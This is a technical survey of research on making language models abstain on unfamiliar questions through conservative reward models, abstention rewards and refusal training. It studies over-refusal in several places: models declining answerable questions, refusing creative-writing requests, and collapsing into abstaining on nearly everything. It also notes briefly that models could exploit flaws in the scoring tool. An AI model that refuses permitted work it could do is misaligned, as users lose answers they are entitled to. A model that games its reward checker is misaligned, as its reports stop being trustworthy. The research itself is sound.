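A standard reward model learns from responses that developers collected independently of it, often from another language model. Some of these responses contain true claims that are unfamiliar to the reward model. Because these responses have high labels, the reward model can learn to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general.

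Kang and colleagues propose a conservative reward model, one that avoids overrating responses about unfamiliar things. They build it in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model to do the task, or show it how with few-shot prompts.
2. Use this model to generate responses to a set of task prompts.
3. Label the responses with their true rewards.
4. Train a reward model on the labelled responses, starting from the same base model.

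The method depends on using the same base model to write the responses and to score them. When a prompt asks about something unfamiliar to the base model, the responses mostly contain false claims, which get low labels. The subject is also unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learns to give low scores to unfamiliar material. The third step still requires a reliable way to check responses, but far fewer need checking than PPO would need to score during training.

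The name "conservative" may be slightly misleading. If 20% of the base model's unfamiliar claims happen to be true, the best blind prediction for each one is a 20% chance that it is true. The reward model would then score such claims roughly correctly on average, rather than underrating them.

### Biographies and plots

Kang and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 2 7B write biographies of named people and describe the premises of films and books. The target responses for supervised fine-tuning were the first sentences of Wikipedia entries. The biography task had 104,539 training examples and the premise task had 10,000, with roughly 5,000 test prompts for each.

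They labelled responses with FActScore, an automated tool that uses GPT-3.5 to split a response into single facts and checks each against retrieved text. They trained a conservative reward model on 10,000 labelled examples from Llama 2 7B and a standard one on 10,000 from GPT-3.5, using the same prompts. In each reward model, one part split a response into facts and the other predicted whether each was true. The total reward was then calculated using the +2 and −3 rule.

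The researchers then trained the supervised model further with PPO, using either the standard or the conservative reward model and keeping the prompts and other training details the same. The table shows the average share of facts that were true in the final responses. Only the 2024 version of Kang and colleagues' paper reports these figures.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
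| PPO with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with the conservative reward model produced more accurate responses on both tasks. The two PPO models gave about the same number of true facts, so most of the difference came from stating fewer false ones. By a rough calculation, the biographies had about 0.9 false facts for every true one with the standard reward model and 0.6 with the conservative one. For plots, the ratio fell from about 0.9 to 0.25.

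The break-even point was 60%, so if a model included only facts that it correctly judged to have a higher chance than that of being true, over 60% of its facts should be true. Only the models trained with conservative rewards exceeded 60%. About one-third of the facts in their biographies were still false, so the method is far from a complete remedy.

In two examples, the model trained with conservative rewards hedged by giving less detail than the supervised model, and never said that it didn't know. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model named the town, the two sisters and the actresses who played them, and got some of these details wrong. The model trained with conservative rewards said only that the film was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and his owner,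 a boy named Jimmy. The other model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which was right about the puppets but wrong about the short films.

### Whether the labels on unfamiliar examples explain the gain

The conservative and standard reward models differed in more than the labels on their unfamiliar examples. The conservative model was trained on responses written by Llama 2 7B and the standard model on responses written by GPT-3.5, but both then had to score responses by Llama 2 7B. The conservative model's training responses were therefore much like the ones it had to score, probably with similar length, phrasing and kinds of mistakes. GPT-3.5 may make different mistakes, so learning to recognise them might help less with scoring Llama 2 7B's responses.

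The overall share of true facts probably also differed. If GPT-3.5's responses were more accurate, the standard reward model's training data would have had more high labels on every kind of question. The model might then overrate Llama's responses even if it had no separate default for unfamiliar facts.

Kang and colleagues also compared the two reward models' scores with the correct rewards. On unfamiliar prompts, the standard model greatly overrated the responses and the conservative one did not. This fits their account, but other causes could produce a similar result. For example, a reward model that gave every response the same fairly high score would also overrate responses to unfamiliar prompts the most, because they contain the most false facts.

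The earlier experiments on short answers provide better evidence for the mechanism. Every MMLU response is a single letter, so writing style can't explain why one reward model's scores approached 1 and another's approached 0. The experiments on long responses show that the four-step method works better than the GPT-3.5 version, but not how much of the gain comes from the labels on unfamiliar facts.

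Researchers could test this by using only Llama's responses for both reward models. They could then add true but unfamiliar facts, written in Llama's style, to one training set and an equal number of true and familiar facts to the other. If the first reward model overrated unfamiliar responses much more than the second, the labels on unfamiliar facts would be responsible.

FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so the models could have learned to exploit any systematic mistake in the tool. This affects both reward models, so it is less of a problem for comparing them than for judging how accurate the responses were.

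### Later tests with newer models

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *TruthRL* and reported the rates. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Their binary scheme gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. Their ternary scheme gave 0 for abstaining instead, so answering should earn more reward on average than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%.

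The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The training questions all came from one of these sets, CRAG.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Ternary rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Binary rewards eliminated abstention and ternary rewards greatly increased it, as expected from the arithmetic. In a separate test where models could use retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues selected questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with ternary rewards abstained on 84.5% of these, while the model trained with binary rewards gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

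They also ran a test that isolates the unfamiliar questions better than the PPO experiments do. For training questions that the model never answered correctly in 256 attempts, they gave +1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response. They kept the binary scheme for the rest. With retrieved documents available, the average share of wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 38.3%. Changing the rewards on unfamiliar training questions was therefore enough to change how the model responded to new ones.

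The ternary scheme reduced wrong answers much further, to 18.8%. This may be because the modified binary scheme treats a question as unknown only if the model fails all 256 attempts at it. A question that the model gets right once in 100 attempts would usually count as known, so the modified binary scheme would still penalize the model for abstaining on it.

The ternary model didn't always abstain when abstaining would have scored better. On MuSiQue, which asks questions that require several facts, Llama answered from memory on about 24% of questions and got only about a third of those right. It should have abstained on most of them, because answering loses points on average when the chance of being right is below 50%. The policy learned on CRAG evidently carried over to harder questions, but not perfectly.

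### Changing how much an abstention earns

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. The models were Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a blind guess earned −0.5 on average. If abstaining earns $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above $(1+a)/2$.

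| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Both models stopped abstaining when abstaining earned no more than a blind guess, and they abstained more as the reward for it increased. The test set had only around 100 questions, so small differences aren't reliable, but the overall trend is clear. Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized is apparently not enough to make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 leading models hardly ever abstained even when the prompt gave a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer.

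The exact thresholds are less well supported. Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, and Llama abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the CRAG questions. With a reward of 0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Llama was right on just 76% of the questions it answered. If it had followed the threshold, that figure should have been higher, because many of its answers should have been nearly certain. It was probably still answering some questions on which abstaining had the higher expected reward.

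The training algorithm may be partly responsible. Standard GRPO divides the differences in reward within each group by their standard deviation. If half the responses in a group are abstentions and half are wrong, this division gives the abstentions +1 and the wrong answers −1, whether an abstention earns 0 or 0.5. The size of the reward for abstaining therefore matters only when the group also contains correct answers.

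*TIAR* (2026) criticises the ternary scheme for using the same 50% threshold however hard the question is. It proposes a reward for abstaining that is 1 when every attempt at a question fails and falls to −1 when every attempt succeeds. This makes the choice between answering and abstaining matter more on very easy and very hard questions. But it seems to leave the threshold unchanged, because at a success rate of 50% both options still earn 0 on average.

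### When the model hardly ever abstains at first

Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on MATH, a collection of difficult open-ended maths problems. The prompt allowed the model to abstain, but before training it did so only 0.03% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained, and it answered 66% of the problems correctly and 34% incorrectly.

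They then fine-tuned Granite to say "I don't know" on problems it had got wrong, before starting reinforcement learning. This time, its abstention rate rose sharply with the reward for abstaining, from 5.4% at −0.95 to 44.4% at −0.5 and 96.1% at 0. This fits the arithmetic for open questions, where a blind guess earns almost −1 on average, so abstaining is better even if its reward is only slightly higher.

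The result was different on MedMCQA, where Granite, after the same preparation, abstained on only 4% to 8% of questions at every abstention reward between −0.5 and 0.1. The low rate at −0.5 makes sense, because a random guess among four options earns the same on average. But at 0 and 0.1 the model should have abstained more often, and the expected rewards don't explain why it didn't.

The model that learned to abstain also did worse on the maths problems. It abstained on 44.4% of them, answered just 21.3% correctly and earned an average reward of about −0.35, compared with 0.32 for the model that never abstained. So reinforcement learning didn't reliably find the policy with the highest reward, and the result depended heavily on the starting model. Kang and colleagues prepared their starting models so that abstentions would occur early in training, so their results don't show that rewards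 alone can make abstaining a model's default.

### When abstention spreads to familiar questions

A reward can be suitable for unfamiliar questions and still lead a model to abstain on questions it could answer. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every MedMCQA question, although it had originally answered 46.8% correctly. Comparing the average rewards for always answering and always abstaining predicts this quite well. Granite would earn about −0.06 per question if it always answered. Always abstaining would earn less than that when the reward for abstaining is −0.5 or −0.25, but more when it is 0 or 0.3. Granite's abstention rate jumped between −0.25 and 0.

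Qwen originally answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, so always answering would earn it 0.35. This is more than it would earn by always abstaining at any of the rewards Jha and colleagues tried, and Qwen never stopped answering altogether. Granite therefore seems to have fallen back on the OCS, the best constant response to all the questions, while Qwen was better at abstaining only on the questions it was likely to get wrong.

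In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found a similar collapse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, was right in 70.1% of its attempts before training. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. At this average accuracy, always answering and always abstaining earn the same average reward when $\lambda$ is $0.701/0.299$, or about 2.3.

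With a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering, although abstaining would have been slightly better at its original accuracy. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended both runs answering at most 3% of the test problems. At that penalty, answering still scores better on average than abstaining when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. With an average accuracy of 70% on problems this easy, the model could presumably solve many of them almost every time, so it had probably stopped answering problems on which it would have earned points.

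Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis of GRPO suggests why this happens. An update on one question also changes the model's responses to others, so learning to abstain on hard problems can make abstention more likely on easy ones. The collapse is difficult to reverse because once every sampled response to a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

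Practice can instead keep a model attempting answers, by making it more accurate before it gives up. Bottman and Oblomkov demonstrated this mainly on a logic task, in which a model could either attempt an answer that a program would check or give an unchecked answer for a guaranteed reward. They compared rewards based on accurate checking with random rewards that had the same average at the start. In nine pairs of runs where the guaranteed reward was initially better, five of the models with accurate checking kept attempting answers and two were undecided, while all nine with random rewards gave up. Accuracy measured before training therefore gives only an approximate threshold for whether a model will give up.

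Rewards for expressing confidence can cause the same collapse. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, had a model answer each question ten times and say whether it was sure or unsure. The model earned a reward for saying "sure" if at least half of the answers had the same meaning as the one it gave, and for saying "unsure" otherwise. They treated "unsure" as an abstention.

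With this reward alone, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could earn the full reward on any question by giving ten different wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". Adding a separate reward for correct answers removed this easy solution.

With both rewards, An and Xu's method carried over fairly well to new sets of questions. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions from ParaRel and tested it on TriviaQA, where it answered 68.4% of questions correctly before training and 61.7% after. A model trained by relabelling unfamiliar questions answered 26.3% correctly. On a score from 0 to 100 that combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones, their method got 70.8 and relabelling got 49.5. A third model, trained by reinforcement learning with a single measure of how much the ten answers disagreed, got 65.0.

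On ParaRel itself, relabelling scored higher than rewards, 79.0 to 74.3. In this experiment, rewards therefore helped by avoiding over-refusal on unfamiliar kinds of question, not by improving accuracy on the training task.

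## Studies that train models to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions

If a model's default response when uncertain follows the labels on its unfamiliar training examples, then relabelling those examples "I don't know" should make it abstain on new unfamiliar questions. Developers already use this technique, called refusal training, to reduce hallucinations. Studies of refusal training test the claim on more varied questions than Kang and colleagues' relabelling experiment on TriviaQA did. They find that models learn to abstain on new unfamiliar questions, but also abstain on some questions they could have answered and still make some kinds of error.

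### Early methods

R-Tuning, by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, and Alignment for Honesty, by Yuqing Yang and colleagues, established the approach in 2023. Both methods treat a question as unknown if the model fails to produce the correct answer under normal conditions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* describes R-Tuning as sorting the training questions into known and unknown, then adding an expression of uncertainty to the responses for the unknown ones. Both methods came out before Kang and colleagues' first paper on language models in March 2024, so the blind-guess hypothesis partly explains a technique that was already in use.

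*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to avoid training on unfamiliar answers. The researchers varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that agreed with what it knew, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. They were studying how well the model could still use its existing knowledge, so this harm is close to the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues describe.

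Replacing an unfamiliar answer with "I don't know" should change the model's default response, and it should also prevent this harm because it leaves no new fact to memorise. If "I don't know" instead comes after the correct answer, the model still trains on the unfamiliar fact, so longer training could do the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found.

### Grading familiarity instead of splitting it in two

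Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the method in *What Models Know*, adds its "I don't know" marker after the answer but gives unfamiliar examples less influence. The base model, Llama 3.2 3B, answers each training question five times, each time after a different set of three worked examples. A second language model judges the answers, and the share it marks correct is the knowledge score $k$. The example then counts in training with a weight of

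$$w = \frac{5k+1}{6}.$$

A question has a weight of 1 if the model always gets it right, one half if the model gets it right in two of five attempts, and one sixth if the model never gets it right. Only questions that the model never gets right receive the marker.

The tests used general questions from HaluEval, medical exam questions from MedQA and science questions from SciQ. The base model scored zero on 48% of the HaluEval questions, 67% of the MedQA questions and 14% of the SciQ questions. These examples carry the marker but have low weights, so the marker has less influence than its frequency suggests. They make up only about 19% of the total weight on HaluEval and about 41% on MedQA.

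The next table compares the method with a version of R-Tuning that used the same marker. A right answer still counts as correct if the model adds the marker to it.

| Dataset | Method | Answers that were correct | Correct answers with the marker | Wrong answers with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 50.2% | 89.5% |
| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 11.4% | 56.1% |
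| MedQA | R-Tuning | 19.7% | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 21.6% | 51.1% |
| SciQ | R-Tuning | 64.6% | 44.4% | 73.7% |
| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 3.7% | 22.2% |

Knowledge weighting greatly reduced the number of correct answers that carried a marker, but it also left many more wrong answers unmarked. For every 100 HaluEval questions, it left about 57 answers unmarked, of which 46% were correct. R-Tuning left only about 22 unmarked, but 67% of those were correct. A user who trusted only unmarked answers would therefore get more correct answers from the knowledge-weighted model, but a higher proportion of the answers they trusted would be wrong.

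Much of the difference between the methods is therefore in how readily they use the marker rather than how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. One simple measure of that ability is the percentage of wrong answers a model marks minus the percentage of correct answers it marks. On HaluEval, this gap was 45 percentage points for knowledge weighting and 39 for R-Tuning. On MedQA, the gaps were 30 and 14 points. On SciQ, R-Tuning had the larger gap, 29 points to 19.

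The knowledge-weighted model was slightly less accurate on all three benchmarks than a model with ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 31.0% on HaluEval, 20.4% on MedQA and 62.7% on SciQ. A model trained with the same weighting but no markers scored 30.5%, 21.1% and 65.9%. The small loss therefore seems to come from training on the markers, not from the weighting.

Replacing the whole answer with the marker worked less well than adding the marker after the answer. On MedQA, the model trained with replacement answered only 7.5% of questions correctly, compared with about 14.5% for the version that added the marker afterward, counting only its unmarked answers to keep the comparison fair. Putting the marker before the answer was also worse, and on HaluEval it raised the share of correct answers with a marker from 11.4% to 26.8%. A model that writes its answer first can use both the question and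 that answer to decide whether to add the marker, while a model that abstains immediately can use only the question.

The base model's knowledge score was measured in the same way for test questions, and the lower the score, the more often the fine-tuned model added the marker. This result is the most directly relevant to the hypothesis, because the model had learned to use the marker on training questions the base model never got right, and it did so most often on new questions of the same sort.

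### The same number of refusals with different results

This pattern could still arise if training on the marker just made the model more likely to express uncertainty. An experiment by Becker and colleagues helps to rule this out. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes from each training response the claims that a base model can't recall, and replaces the response with a refusal if too little is left. They made three versions of the training data for Qwen 3 4B, with the same prompts and with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers each. The versions differed only in how many of the factual claims in the answers the model could recall.

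| Claims known to the base model | Refusals on 500 biographies | Refusals on 500 WildHalu prompts | Biography claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 97 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 45 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 22 | 39.1% |

WildHalu contains questions about real people and things, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. The model almost stopped refusing to write biographies when half of the claims in its training answers were unfamiliar, even though this version was trained on exactly as many refusals as the other two. If the model had defaulted to the most common response in the whole training set, all three versions would have behaved alike.

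The blind-guess hypothesis explains the difference. When the answers contain only known claims, nearly all the labels on unfamiliar material are refusals. When the answers also contain unfamiliar claims, the model is trained both to refuse and to answer on unfamiliar material, and answers outnumber refusals by almost six to one. Developers who add a few hundred refusals to an ordinary fine-tuning set may therefore see little effect, because the rest of the set trains the model to answer unfamiliar questions.

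The experiment used one model and one dataset. As the share of known claims fell, the training answers also became slightly shorter, from 16.5 to 12.6 claims per response, but that seems unlikely to explain the drop in refusals from 214 to 13.

The same competition could later undo refusal training if someone fine-tunes the model again on facts it doesn't know. *Don't Make It Up* reports that conventional fine-tuning on new knowledge can shift a model's internal activations enough to weaken its ability to express uncertainty.

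### Over-refusal and where to put the cut-off

Over-refusal means abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. Some of it results directly from where developers set the cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, a 60% chance on each of another 20, a 30% chance on each of another 20, and no chance on the remaining 30. Suppose also that it learns to abstain on exactly the questions where its chance is below the cut-off.

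| Cut-off | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| 50% | 39 | 11 | 50 | 6 |
| 80% | 27 | 3 | 70 | 18 |

The lowest cut-off prevents 30 wrong answers without losing any correct ones. Raising it to 50% prevents 14 more wrong answers but loses 6 correct ones, and raising it again to 80% prevents only 8 more and loses another 12. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. The cut-off therefore controls the same trade-off as the relative sizes of the rewards in reinforcement learning.

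Over-refusal gets worse if the model can't tell the groups apart well. Suppose the cut-off is 50% and the model also abstains on a random third of the questions above it. It then loses another 13 correct answers and prevents only about 4 wrong ones. Developers can't fix this by moving the cut-off, because the model doesn't follow it accurately.

The knowledge-weighted method has a low cut-off because a question gets the marker only if all five attempts fail. A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time has a 59% chance of getting the marker, and one it answers correctly 30% of the time has a 17% chance. Kang and colleagues' rule for TriviaQA has a cut-off near 50%.

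How developers check answers also changes the cut-off. *What Models Know* compared its language-model judge with a rule that accepted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly. The judge agreed with a human annotator on more than 93% of answers, and the rule agreed on only 63% to 71%. Because the rule rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference, it gave 67% of the HaluEval questions a score of zero, compared with 48% under the judge. After training with the rule's scores, the model put the marker on 25.4% of its correct answers, compared with 11.4% after training with the judge's scores.

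The weights also matter. When the judge's scores were still used but all examples were weighted equally, the share of correct answers that carried the marker rose to 22.3% on HaluEval and from 21.6% to 41.8% on MedQA. The labels were the same, so a model can over-refuse because the abstention examples have too much influence, even when those examples use suitable questions.

### Questions from outside the training set

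Becker and colleagues tested their model on UnknownBench, which pairs answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable question: those with a false premise, those about invented concepts, and real questions in which an invented word replaces a noun. The table compares Recall Rewrite with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts. The refusal rates for answerable questions are calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

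| Why the question is unanswerable | Training | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Ordinary | 57% | 12% |
| False premise | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% |
| Invented concept | Ordinary | 44% | 12% |
| Invented concept | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% |
| Invented noun | Ordinary | 51% | 24% |
| Invented noun | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% |

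Recall Rewrite improved refusal most on questions containing an invented word, which is entirely unfamiliar. It helped much less on questions with false premises, where the words and things mentioned may be familiar and only the relation between them is wrong. In the false-premise group, refusals rose more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones.

Some refusals of answerable questions are probably justified, because a small model doesn't know every answer. But others clearly aren't. On an instruction-following test, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

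The knowledge-weighted model gave similar results on the same kinds of invented material. It added the marker to 67% of the questions about invented concepts and 50% of the answerable questions paired with them. On SelfAware, another set of answerable and unanswerable questions, it added the marker more often to answerable questions (42%) than to unanswerable ones (16%). A question can be unanswerable without mentioning anything obscure, for example because nobody has settled the answer, and training on obscure facts does not teach a model to abstain on such questions.

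Low abstention precision is often cited as evidence against refusal training. Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) trained Gemma 3 4B on questions about American rivers, using a version of R-Tuning that replaced incorrect answers with "I don't know". They report an abstention precision of 56.7%, which they describe as barely better than chance.

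This figure is weak evidence of whether the model recognised unfamiliar questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov counted an abstention as appropriate only if their database of facts didn't support an answer. If the database contained the length of a river and the model didn't know it, saying "I don't know" counted as a mistake. The original model answered only 16.7% of its test questions correctly, so there must have been many such cases. The result also comes from a single run, in a paper that proposes checking answers against a database as an alternative to refusal training.

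### Errors that come from real associations

A more serious limit concerns errors in which the model does recall something about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate the difference with two wrong birthplaces. A model may guess that Brenda Johnston, a woman it knows nothing about, was born in Portland. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned a strong link between him and the city.

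The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Whenever a model was wrong, they blocked its attention to the words naming the person and measured how much its output changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

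The names make this division sound cleaner than it is. An unassociated error depends on the subject less than the average correct answer does, but the model may still have recalled something. Some correct answers must also fall below that average.

Cheang and colleagues then trained one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and another to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated errors. Both copies also trained on 1,000 correct answers, which they were meant to keep giving. The tests used 200 new prompts of each type.

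- The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new prompts of that type, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those that the model had originally answered correctly.
- The copy trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new prompts of the same type and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors.

The first copy was therefore no more likely to refuse an associated error than a correct answer.

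The second copy served as a control. It was trained on as many refusals as the first, but on prompts where the model relied strongly on what it had stored about the person. It refused on 23.5% of unassociated errors, compared with 82% for the first copy. As in Becker and colleagues' experiment, refusals changed the default for unfamiliar questions only when the training data paired refusals with such questions.

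### Why the two kinds of error differ inside the model

Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model represents the prompts. A language model computes its next word from a long list of numbers at the last word of the prompt. This list contains information from the sentence pattern, such as "The name of the father of", and information that attention has brought forward about the person.

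When little information about the person arrives, the lists mostly reflect the sentence pattern and are similar for different unknown people, but when a lot arrives, they differ from person to person. Cheang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. In Llama's early layers, it was about 0.9 within every group. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.5 for unassociated errors and about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers.

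Unassociated errors therefore form a fairly compact cluster, and a model that learns to refuse in one part of the cluster will tend to refuse in the rest. Associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for two well-separated groups and near 0 for two that overlap, was 0.40 for unassociated errors and correct answers but 0.002 for associated errors and correct answers. A model that learns to refuse on one associated error learns something about that person but very little that applies to other associated errors.

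Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much information came from the subject, so part of this contrast follows from their definitions. To check whether the difference was broader, they also directly corrupted the model's representations of the person and of the last word. Both interventions changed the output much more for associated errors and correct answers than for unassociated errors.

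Their measurements also provide evidence on whether language models share the mechanism that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers. In Llama's middle layers, the representations of people about whom the model made unassociated errors were about 5% smaller than those of people it answered correctly about. In the layer with the largest difference, a smaller share of these representations also lay in the main directions that the weights use. When making these errors, the model spread its probabilities over many possible answers, as it would for a blind guess. These effects are in the same direction as the classifier results, but a 5% difference is small, and the study didn't test whether it caused the spread.

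Associated errors are most common on well-known subjects. On the people whose Wikipedia pages are read most, Llama was right 52% of the time, made associated errors 14% of the time and made unassociated errors 34% of the time. Associated errors were almost 30% of its mistakes about these people, compared with about 1% for the least-read group. Users presumably ask more about famous people than obscure ones, so refusal training may look better on tests full of obscure names than it does in use.

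### When a surname is enough to suggest an answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, deliberately created such associations. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city, university and employer, and linked surnames to particular attributes. A person had the attribute linked to their surname with probability $\rho$, and a random one otherwise. They pretrained small models on half of the people, then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about some of that half and to say "I don't know" about people who weren't in the pretraining data. Both groups had the same mix of names, so a person's surname didn't indicate which group they were in.

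As $\rho$ increased, the models refused fewer questions about new unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Wang and colleagues saw both effects in models with between 100 million and one billion parameters, and the larger models did no better.

The fine-tuning labels for unknown people were "I don't know" at every value of $\rho$, so the labels alone can't explain the change. The likely cause is that the model can now infer a plausible answer from a surname, whether or not it has seen the person, which makes unknown people look like known ones. The fall in accuracy on known people fits this explanation. If surnames predict the answers well, a model could answer most questions about known people from their surnames alone, so the lost accuracy may come partly from refusing questions about people it had seen.

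Wang and colleagues also prove a related result for kernel regression, a simple learning method that approximates very wide neural networks. In one part of their artificial data, a visible feature predicts the label 99% of the time, with labels of +1 and −1. In another part, the label is a coin toss. Given enough data, a predictor that generalises well approaches an output of

$$0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$$

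or −0.98 in the first part, and 0 in the second. It gives these confident outputs for examples it has never seen, so a rule that flags low confidence will miss them. The predictor is doing what it should, because the association really does hold in most cases. The problem is that its confidence reflects the strength of the association, not whether it has learned the particular fact.

### How much a poor familiarity signal explains

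A defender of the blind-guess hypothesis can reply that these failures don't contradict it, because it covers only questions that the model internally represents as unfamiliar. On this view, the failures reflect a poor familiarity signal.

The evidence supports much of this reply. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, refusals became rarer when associations made unknown people look familiar, although the labels stayed the same. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, refusal carried over well within a group of errors with similar internal representations, but hardly at all to errors whose representations overlapped with those of correct answers. When the prompt included a paragraph with relevant information, the knowledge-weighted model put the marker on 3.5% of its correct HaluEval answers, down from 11.4%, so the marker depended at least partly on whether the model had the information it needed.

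But researchers could use this reply to excuse any failure unless they measure the signal separately from the refusals. Cheang and colleagues measured it separately by training detectors to tell errors from correct answers. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random error above a random correct answer, where 50% is chance. For Llama, a detector that used the representation of the last word scored 93% on unassociated errors but only 69% on associated ones. The probability that the model gave its own answer scored 86% and 49%, respectively. On this evidence, the signal is strong for unassociated errors and weak for associated ones, as it must be for the reply to hold.

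However, the signal doesn't explain all of the over-refusal. At one setting, a detector caught 86.7% of the unassociated errors while wrongly flagging 7.5% of the correct answers. The model trained to refuse the same kind of error caught 82%, but it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. The information needed to avoid most of those mistaken refusals was apparently available, but fine-tuning didn't fully use it.

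## Observations of released models: how they treat questions they cannot answer

The blind-guess hypothesis requires that a fine-tuned model have an internal signal that a question is unfamiliar, and that fine-tuning have linked a default response to that signal. Researchers have found evidence of both in released models. Benchmark results also show that two models with about the same amount of knowledge can have very different defaults.

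### A signal that exists before fine-tuning

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

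To search inside the models, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the long list of numbers a model computes at each word as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Each component has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the text. For every component, they compared how often it was active on unknown and known names:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}.$$

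A component active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find components that respond to known names. They then picked the component whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, to avoid one that only detected, for example, obscure songs.

The best components were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The components for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

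All of these components came from the base model, before any fine-tuning for conversation. Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether they affected the chat model, which Google had trained to abstain when it lacks information. They added a multiple $\alpha$ of a component's direction $d$ to the model's internal numbers $x$:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d.$$

The unmodified smaller model abstained on some of the 100 test questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name component made it abstain on almost all of them, while strengthening the known-name component made it abstain slightly less often. Strengthening the unknown-name component also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

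These interventions were about twice the size of the model's own internal numbers at that point, so some change in behaviour isn't surprising. In a more convincing test, Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no part of the model could write anything in the unknown-name direction, and the model then abstained much less often. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

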